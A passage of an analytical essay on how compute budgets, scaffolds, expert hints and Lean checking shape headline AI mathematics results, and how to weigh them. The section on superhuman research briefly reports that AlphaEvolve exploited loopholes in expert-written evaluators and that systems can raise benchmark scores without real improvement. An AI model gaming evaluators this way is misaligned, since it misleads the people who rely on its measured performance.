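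Finally, a reader may want to know whether the ability would carry over to work that no program can check. This depends on how the system selected its answer, and the difficulty of the theorem is little help in judging it. Epoch AI found the 2025 Olympiad interesting because people agree closely on what makes a prose proof valid, but no program could check one. Five contest proofs may therefore be better evidence that the ability carries over than a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the contest mathematics is far easier.

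### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Outsiders can't rerun most headline results with one input changed, but researchers have done this on smaller problems. Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* showed in 2024 that a small model could keep solving new problems over thousands of attempts. Later studies have used stronger models and also varied the length of the reasoning, the scaffold and the hints.

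#### Longer reasoning

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 on 60 questions from the AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. The model solved 37.8% with 2,000 tokens per question, 46.5% with 4,000, 50.2% with 6,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added almost nine percentage points, and each further 2,000 added fewer than four.

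On harder problems, extra tokens keep helping up to a much higher limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same scaffold and ran each one ten times per problem. Raising the limit on FrontierMath from one million tokens to ten million increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. The gain differed widely between models, and the test used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so solving one more problem in every run would raise a model's score by more than eight points. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the limit rose. If that pattern holds, a test with a tight limit will underrate new models more than old ones.

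#### Many short attempts or one long one

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help*, asked how best to use a fixed number of output tokens. They gave four models 57 Olympiad-level problems and 1.6 million output tokens per problem, divided into eight blocks of 200,000. A model could use the blocks for eight separate attempts, for one long attempt in which it repeatedly criticised and revised its proof, or for something in between. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of Olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 they checked.

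Their explanation separates finding a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a workable strategy in each block. If it can always finish the proof in the same block, eight one-block attempts and one eight-block attempt have the same chance of success, 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. But if finishing the proof also takes the next block, the one-block attempts never succeed. The eight-block attempt succeeds whenever the model finds the strategy in the first seven blocks, a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

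To measure the second stage alone, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a correct strategy at the start. GPT-5.5 then finished 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, so it had little to gain from longer attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 113 within one block and 153 within eight. Without hints, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did better when the budget was split among more attempts, succeeding in 93 of 171 trials with four attempts and 77 with two.

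The type of answer matters too. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a majority vote among separate solutions did better than asking a model to answer the same AIME question up to eight times in a row. Seeing its earlier answers seems to make a model explore less, and AIME's whole-number answers are well suited to voting. More attempts and longer reasoning therefore don't trade off at a fixed rate, and readers can't judge from a token count alone how well a laboratory used its compute.

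#### Hints

The same study by Hasan and colleagues measures expert guidance most clearly. On 35 problems from 2026 contests, each model made three one-block attempts per problem under three conditions: with no hint, with a hint meant for a different problem, and with a correct solution outline of at most 25 words.

| Model | Solved with no hint, of 105 attempts | With another problem's hint | With the correct hint |
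|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 |

The irrelevant hints did not help, so the content of the correct ones must have made the difference. A 25-word hint from someone who knew the solution also helped far more than another 200,000 tokens of the model's own work. Hasan and colleagues let attempts that had failed after three blocks continue for a fourth. Across the four models, 15 of 176 succeeded without a hint and 77 of 176 with one.

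Nobody can write such a hint for an open problem, because nobody knows the solution. An expert's suggestion might be wrong and do harm, as the irrelevant hints seem to have done to Muse. The experiment therefore probably overstates what Levent Alpöge's guidance added on the Riemann hypothesis, but it shows that a small amount of text can account for much of a result.

#### Scaffolds and checkers

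With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's Codex alone solved 34 of 100 problems that required Lean proofs. A larger workflow around the same model solved 63, according to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026). The workflow runs repeated sessions of solving and reviewing, and stores proved results in a wiki for later sessions. It also uses much more agent time, so it is hard to tell how many of the 29 extra solutions came from better organisation and how many from longer work.

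Using more agents does not always produce more ideas. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an attempt to solve university contest problems in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 directed the others and wrote their strategies. It sent more than 80 agents to each of two hard problems, and many ran into the same difficulty without a new approach. A reader who judged by the number of agents would overestimate how much of each problem they had explored.

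The largest effect in any of these studies came from stopping models from running their Lean code. In *AutoformBench* (2026), models had to fill in missing Lean proofs from advanced mathematics, with up to $200 of computing per problem. With their normal tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved between 36 and 45 of 72 problems. Without the two tools for running Lean code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved four and Gemini one. In a separate test, removing the textbook that the problems came from made no significant difference.

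Syntax errors must account for part of this collapse, since a programmer who could never run a program would also make many small mistakes. But Lean's feedback clearly also guides the model throughout the search, so results that depend on it are weak evidence of how the same model would perform in a field without a similar tool.

### Best performance and consistent performance

Pass@k requires only one of k attempts to be correct. A stricter measure, usually written pass^k, requires all k to be correct. A model that is right half the time has a 94% chance of getting at least one of four independent attempts right and a 6% chance of getting all four right.

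Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with several tries they had at least one success in every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

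These figures don't transfer directly to mathematics. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and every starting question was one that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test concentrates on weak spots. But research-level problems show a similar gap. GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's 48 hardest problems in each of two runs. Epoch AI counted eight solved in total, so the model solved only four in both runs. Its score was 17% counting problems solved in either run, 13% in each run, and 8% counting only those solved in both.

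Which figure to use depends on whether the answer will be checked. Mathematicians need only one correct proof of a theorem, so if Lean can identify a correct attempt, best performance is the right measure. An engineer who relies on an unchecked calculation needs the figure for consistent performance. Nearly all headline results in mathematics are of the first kind.

There is good evidence that newer models solve more problems and solve them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into reach, the share of problems a model solves in at least two separate runs, and reliability, how often it succeeds on those problems. On FrontierMath, newer models gained significantly on both. They did not need significantly fewer tokens per solved problem, though they were also solving harder problems.

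### How fast the price of the same performance falls

A result that costs millions of dollars today may be affordable soon. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark scores with the prices customers paid between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the price of a given level of performance on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

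Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) compares how many output tokens two models used to solve about 27% of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about five million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months, or about five per year.

An older Epoch AI analysis found much faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold per year depending on the task. But it compared prices per token, and newer reasoning models use far more tokens per question. Epoch AI now considers that analysis weak evidence for the cost of a finished answer.

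Setting a new record has become more expensive, even as the cost of matching the previous year's performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running a frontier model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

If the lower range applied to Navier–Stokes, a $6.5 million search would cost $650,000 to $1.3 million after one year and $65,000 to $260,000 after two. This is only an illustration, because the trend comes from benchmark questions, not from thousands of agents working together. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. Still, unless prices fell much more slowly than fivefold a year, the cost of a proof in 2026 would be a poor guide to its cost in 2030.

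### Discounting a result for its compute and help

Some readers would credit a model only with what remains after subtracting the compute, the scaffold and the human help. They can point out that the o3 customers could buy in April 2025 scored well below the one in OpenAI's announcement. They can also cite the hint experiment, in which 25 words nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score. If an announcement leaves out a similar hint, readers will credit the model with someone else's idea.

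The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument, summarised by Epoch AI, about the recurring cost of test-time compute. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, matching the first improvement through training would take 10,000 times as much training compute. If recent progress depends on longer and longer runs, a headline result may reflect what a laboratory can afford more than how capable its model has become. Data from Gundlach and colleagues partly support this. Holding cost fixed removes about half of the measured progress on a test of graduate-level science, but much less on AIME-style mathematics.

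Epoch AI replies that Ord's estimate comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, that better training methods could change the rate, and that the cost of a given ability falls quickly anyway.

No fixed amount can be subtracted from a result to account for hints or compute, because their value depends on the model. The correct hints added 40 successes for GPT-5.4, 28 for Opus, 24 for Muse and 21 for GPT-5.5. A hundred more attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems produced no additional solutions from GPT-5, while a better model might have solved some of them on the first try. When the effect of one input depends on another, one can ask what would have happened without one of them, but cannot assign each a percentage of the proof.

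Giving an AI result less credit because of its compute, scaffolding and human setup makes sense for a buyer who will not have the same resources, but it is too harsh as a general rule for judging what AI can do. Human mathematicians also depend on time, libraries and colleagues, and nobody thinks less of a theorem because its author spent seven years on it.

### Taking a checked proof at full value

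Others hold that a proof should not count for less because of how it was found, once Lean has accepted it. In most sciences, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If researchers test a useless drug in 20 trials, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one trial makes it look effective, so readers need to know about the other 19. But Lean will not accept a proof of a false theorem, however many attempts are made, unless the checker has a bug. Publishing only the successes hides the failures but does not affect whether the published theorems are true.

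On this view, the compute does not matter either, because anyone with enough money can buy it. Human guidance is no objection, because experts will keep using these systems, and what an expert and a model can prove together is what will affect mathematics. A reader who asks what the model did alone may be asking about a situation that seldom arises.

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct, provided that the formal statement is the intended one, but it can't show how often the model succeeds. Suppose two laboratories each publish ten checked proofs, but one tried 12 problems and the other tried 5,000 of the same difficulty. Their theorems are equally sound, but the first laboratory's system has about an 83% chance of solving the next such problem, while the second's has about a 0.2% chance.

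Other researchers can buy computing time, but they could not buy access to the models that produced several of the autumn results.

### Treating heavy setups as previews

A third group sees a result that needed a heavy setup as a forecast. They expect a later model to do in one attempt what now takes a thousand. They reason that if a model can produce the right idea even once, its developers only have to make that success more frequent, which is easier than creating an ability from nothing. If they are right, it is a mistake to discount a result because of its heavy setup, since such results are the best available indication of what ordinary users will have next year.

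FrontierMath allows a fairly direct test of what a higher score means, because most of its problems are private. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by many different models. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems in the first three tiers, while all the runs together had solved 57%. Greg Burnham suggested watching whether later models gained mostly on problems that some run had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or on problems that no run had solved, which would mean new ability.

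Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in a single run and, by Epoch AI's count, four that no model had solved before. A few months later, ten attempts by GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the tier. The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro also reached 38%, in one run, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Pro version uses more computing on each answer, so matching ten GPT-5.4 attempts in one run is less impressive than it looks.

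Forecasts based on pooled attempts may even be too cautious. Burnham guessed that repeated runs of the 2025 models would never take the pooled total above 70%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 alone scored 87%, although on the corrected version of the benchmark.

The forecast is much harder to test on famous theorems, because a later model may remember the published proof. A fair test would need new problems of equal difficulty, and nobody knows how to certify that an unsolved problem is exactly as hard as Navier–Stokes was. Falling prices may also make a search that costs ten times too much affordable in a year or so, but the need for expert guidance follows no such steady trend. Nobody can say when a model will stop needing someone like Alpöge to choose the direction, or whether it already has.

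Still, this position has the best record so far. Treating each result since December 2024 that relied on heavy inputs as a preview would have given a reader a roughly correct view of what came next, while heavily discounting those results would have led to repeated surprises. The position works best when the extra input was computing. If it was a person's idea, the reader should be less sure about when similar results will follow.

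### What the inputs imply about superhuman research

When AI systems have Lean, plenty of compute and a precise statement to prove, they can now do things that no person has done. Research also includes choosing the question, judging whether the answer matters, and working for long periods without a reliable test of success. The headline results are weaker evidence that AI systems can do these things, because people or proof checkers did most of that work.

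People chose the target in almost every case. Many doctoral students also get their problems from a supervisor, so this doesn't make the systems worse than human researchers in general. But supervisors need skills that the students have not yet shown, including a sense of which problems are worthwhile and within reach. There is little direct evidence of how well models judge this. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters were also far off, so this mainly shows that judging what is within reach is difficult for everyone.

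Whether an AI system can judge importance is harder to test. A system can rank open problems, and Leech and colleagues used such a ranking to describe OpenAI's October results. To check the ranking, mathematicians would have to see which solutions led to further work, which can take decades. More attempts don't help when feedback is that slow. Researchers could start by letting a system choose its own questions for a year, publishing all of them, and asking specialists to compare them with questions from people without knowing which are which. No laboratory behind the seven results has reported a test like this.

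The lack of a quick, trustworthy check may matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. The first claim fits the experiments above well, but the second depends on how quick and trustworthy the tests are. Parts of AI research are clearly testable, such as whether a program runs faster or a new training method raises a score. But Lean can check a proof in minutes and is almost impossible to fool, whereas a training experiment may take weeks, and a system can raise a benchmark score without improving anything people care about. AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes even in evaluators written by expert mathematicians.

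Many research tasks lie between these extremes. Progress on them will depend on how well models judge their own work, so results obtained without a checker deserve more attention than they usually get. Finding a fruitful new question, or correctly abandoning a bad one, would be much harder to put in a headline than another Lean proof, but it would be better evidence of superhuman research ability.

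### One headline with the inputs included

Dent's news report on OpenAI's October release had the headline "OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems". With the denominator, cost, guidance and checking as they stood on 10 October, it might read:

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 groups of results, 63% of which it describes as full solutions. It says nearly all came from one prompt to one agent, but it has published only ten of the prompts. The average result took computing worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, not counting the failures. Lean has accepted the main results of 300 of the 722 manuscripts, though nobody has confirmed that all the formal statements are the intended ones. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14.

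The original headline was true, but the longer version adds that the "hundreds" of solved problems were only about one in eleven of the total. It drops the word "major" because OpenAI did not explain how it chose the list. It also lets readers know to look for a theorem's Lean certificate before building on it.

The low cost makes the release more impressive, so it would be a mistake to discount it as a product of heavy computing. Leech and colleagues estimate that a new theorem can cost less than a laptop, which few readers of the short headline would have guessed.

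Even the new version lacks the number of attempts at each problem, which OpenAI has not published. It is too long for a headline, but it would fit in the first two paragraphs of the article.
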